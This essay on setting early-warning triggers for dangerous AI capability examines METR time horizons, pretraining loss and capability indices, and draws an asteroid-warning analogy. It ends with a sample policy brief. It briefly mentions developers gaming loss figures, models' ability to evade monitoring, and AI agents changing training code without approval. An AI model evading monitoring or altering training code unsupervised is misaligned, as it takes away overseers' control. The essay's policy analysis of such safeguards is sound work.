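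Within months, the new task set also had too few long tasks to measure the models reliably. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

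An indicator has to be accurate at the trigger, which is well below the dangerous level. With a quarterly review and a trigger at 12% of the dangerous level, a test that is reliable for tasks of up to 16 hours can give enough warning if the danger begins at tasks of up to about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. If the danger begins beyond that, the institute would need a new test before models reached the limit of the old one. METR posted its notice on May 8 and published results on a longer set of tasks on November 20. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would have more than tripled between those dates.

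### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published that update for METR. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is rough.

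METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who had promised to act when a model "passes METR's judgement test" could use these results to argue that the model had passed or that it hadn't. Whoever writes a trigger would have to specify whether it requires a rating above the bar or a design that METR's staff actually use. There are also too few of these tasks to project a trend.

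AI seems to do much worse on ordinary work than on tidy tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on the jobs its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

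Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The longer horizons are projections from a capability index, not METR's measurements of those models. Employees' jobs also depend on knowledge of the company, and some may be impossible as written. But if the danger is that AI will take over research inside a company, the company's own jobs are more relevant than METR's tasks. It makes sense to follow both, without treating a week on METR's chart as a week of an employee's work.

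### Is the time horizon statistically sound?

Two analyses in the autumn of 2026 tested the assumptions behind METR's figures. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises. It hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

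Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be due to the tasks. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to what METR assumed, so triggers set at many hours are less affected.

METR also treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, let them vary and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the task times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

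A 2.3-fold error in a model's measured horizon equals about 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of warning. If the true horizon may be that much longer than the measured one, the institute should divide its trigger by 2.3, lowering it from 12% to about 5% of the dangerous level. It doesn't need to do this if it set the dangerous level using the same tests, because a constant error would affect both figures equally. METR's measure is therefore better for tracking how fast AI is improving than for judging whether it can do a month of somebody's work.

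### Pretraining loss or a capability index?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a very different indicator, pretraining loss. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly they predict. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that testers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, since −ln(0.5) is 0.69. At 40% the loss would be 0.92. Researchers also call this log-perplexity.

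*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under the proposal, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know which ones.

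Loss is a good early indicator in some ways, because developers can measure it before the later stages of training and it has not hit a ceiling as exam scores have. It also showed a sharp change in pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

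That change would have made a trigger based on the old trend go off too late. Suppose a regulator in 2025 wanted 11 months' warning before models reached a loss of 0.70. At the old pace, loss would fall by 0.02 in that time, so the regulator would have set the trigger at 0.72. At the new pace, models would go from 0.72 to 0.70 in about six weeks. To get 11 months' warning now, the regulator would have to set the trigger at 0.84.

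The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is probably real, but relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code and acknowledges that the sample is small.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply, lists the figures Kaplan used. The index is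 Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, with the lowest loss, but came third on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A threshold based on loss would have treated models with similar loss as equally capable.

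Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their loss figures by changing how they train or test, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example of gaming the loss figures. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it would give no probability to any word with a Z. They expect auditors to catch tricks that crude but perhaps not subtler ones. They also warn that developers would keep finding better training methods and could make a sudden jump if the limit ended. Even so, they prefer the limit to nothing, because it would slow progress for a while and could later cover more than pretraining.

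Two companies' losses also can't be compared directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage is equally hard for two models to predict, but one splits it into 25% more tokens, that model's average loss per token will be 20% lower. Measuring loss per character on the same passage would remove this problem. For now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

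Unlike loss, the index reflects what finished models can do, so it registered the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But an index depends on benchmarks that become less informative over time and that developers can prepare for, and it is available only once the model exists.

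Kaplan is right that loss would make a poor sole limit, since it would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025. It is still worth publishing, because a sudden fall in loss can warn a developer to test the next model more thoroughly. The index and specific tests can then show what the model does. Neither loss nor the index measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Kaplan wants to track several things, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to watch how much development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

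### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have used published triggers on a real threat. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres across that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network already had a published rule to issue a warning for any object over 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. The estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network issued its warning within days. Under another published rule, an international group of space agencies starts to consider missions when an object over 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Planning for responses on the ground, such as evacuations, starts at a 10% chance, for objects over 20 metres that could hit within 20 years.

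NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week, though nobody had made a mistake. Astronomers at first knew only that in 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that included the Earth. Suppose the strip was 100 Earth widths long and the asteroid was equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance of a hit was then 1%. New observations cut the strip to 33 Earth widths, with the Earth still inside, so the chance rose to 3%. Further observations cut it again and left the Earth outside, so the chance fell almost to zero.

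A rise of this kind does not mean that the next change will also be upward. If a forecaster is well calibrated, an estimate of 1% has about one chance in three of reaching 3% before it drops to zero (one third of 3% is 1%). Even at 3%, the asteroid would miss 97 times out of 100. The estimated risk from an AI model can also rise before it falls, if early tests rule out some harmless explanations for a worrying result and a better test then rules out the danger.

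The warning was useful even though the asteroid will miss, because it cost little and led astronomers to point more telescopes at the asteroid. More expensive steps had higher thresholds. AI developers can copy this arrangement by setting separate thresholds for running further tests, building safeguards and switching them on. They will find it harder to choose the values, because astronomers can calculate an orbit from well-understood physics, and publishing a threshold does not change the orbit.

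### False alarms

A trigger that gives early warning will sometimes raise a false alarm. If an institute checks an indicator every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. People may then stop taking the alarms seriously.

The institute could wait to act until a second, independent test is also positive. That would lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% at each check and 3% over a year. But if each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time, and the second test takes time. One positive result should be enough for a cheap step such as further testing, but waiting for confirmation makes more sense before a step that would disrupt many people's work.

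Publishing how often a trigger is expected to be a false alarm also helps. When an asteroid warning issued at a 1% chance of impact is followed by a miss, the system has worked as intended, but ten impacts in a row after such warnings would mean the estimates were far too low.

### Thresholds that move

When an indicator gets close to its trigger, the people who would have to act may find reasons to change the trigger. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the new standard is lower, as with Anthropic's revised thresholds.

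A change in the test can unintentionally have the same effect. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A trigger set at three hours would have gone off because of the new tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

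Developers can keep a trigger meaningful by naming the version of the test it refers to. When the test changes, they can score some models on both versions and use the results to convert the trigger to the new version. If they want to raise a threshold for any other reason, they can publish the reason and apply the change only to models they have not yet tested. Otherwise they could avoid acting on a result that crosses the threshold by raising the threshold afterward.

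### News that comes too late

A trigger is useless to people who learn the result only after the safeguards should have been working. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its time-horizon tests, and it publishes a result only once the model is public and the estimate is good enough. It measured Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May.

Companies can take much longer. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster with models from about February 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until late November. An indicator that doubles every 3.6 months would grow more than fivefold in those nine months. Anthropic had published no such curve before December. It also redacted evidence from METR's study, so outsiders could not have used that evidence as a trigger.

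Competitors also learn from published figures, so a company could instead give the figure to a regulator in confidence within, say, two weeks of measuring it, and publish it later. If safeguards take six months to put in place and reviews are quarterly, cutting the reporting time from two months to two weeks would raise the trigger from 12% of the dangerous level to 16%, giving the regulator fewer false alarms for the same amount of warning.

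### A specimen watching brief

Suppose a government institute worries that AI able to do a month's work in AI research could make progress too fast for developers to supervise. The institute sets the dangerous level at a 50% time horizon of 160 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks. Its safeguards, which take six months to set up, are inspectors inside the companies and a system that stops AI agents from changing training code without approval.

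The institute should start building the safeguards when the published horizon passes 28 hours, nine months before models reach 160 hours. That allows time for construction, plus three months for the monthly review and reporting delays. Switching the safeguards on takes no time, so the institute needs only the three months and can wait until the published horizon passes 90 hours. The published horizon is already about 40 hours, which is past the trigger for building but not the one for switching on.

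If the published horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 160 hours in late June 2027, and the models will have reached that level in late April. Safeguards begun now will not be ready until early June, so the institute also needs a temporary rule. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the published horizon would reach 160 hours in January 2028. The probability in the brief is a judgement based on these dates and on doubts about the current reading.

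| Item | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for some model, on its November 2026 tasks or after conversion to them. |
| Probability | 65% |
| Latest evidence | The horizon is about 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. Most of the human times are estimates. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. |
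| Policy for now | Start building the safeguards, because the horizon has passed 28 hours. Developers report new measurements to the institute within two weeks. |
| Trigger for switching on | A published horizon of 90 hours, expected in late March 2027. Until the safeguards are ready, a person must approve every change that an AI agent makes to training code. |
| Reasons to act sooner | METR's staff use a test that a model designed; Anthropic announces that it has met its own threshold for accelerated research; or two new measurements imply a doubling time under three months. The institute then recalculates both triggers within a week. |
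| Reason to relax | The best published horizon is still below 72 hours on 20 May 2027, which would mean growth slower than one doubling every seven months. The probability falls to 25%, and the institute reconsiders the cost of the safeguards. |
| Confirmation | One measurement is enough to start building. Switching on also needs a second team's result, or two weeks without one. |
| Changes to the brief | The institute publishes each change with its reason. It cannot raise a trigger for a model that someone has already tested. |
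| Next review | 5 January 2027, then monthly. The brief expires on 31 December 2027 unless the institute renews it with new evidence. |
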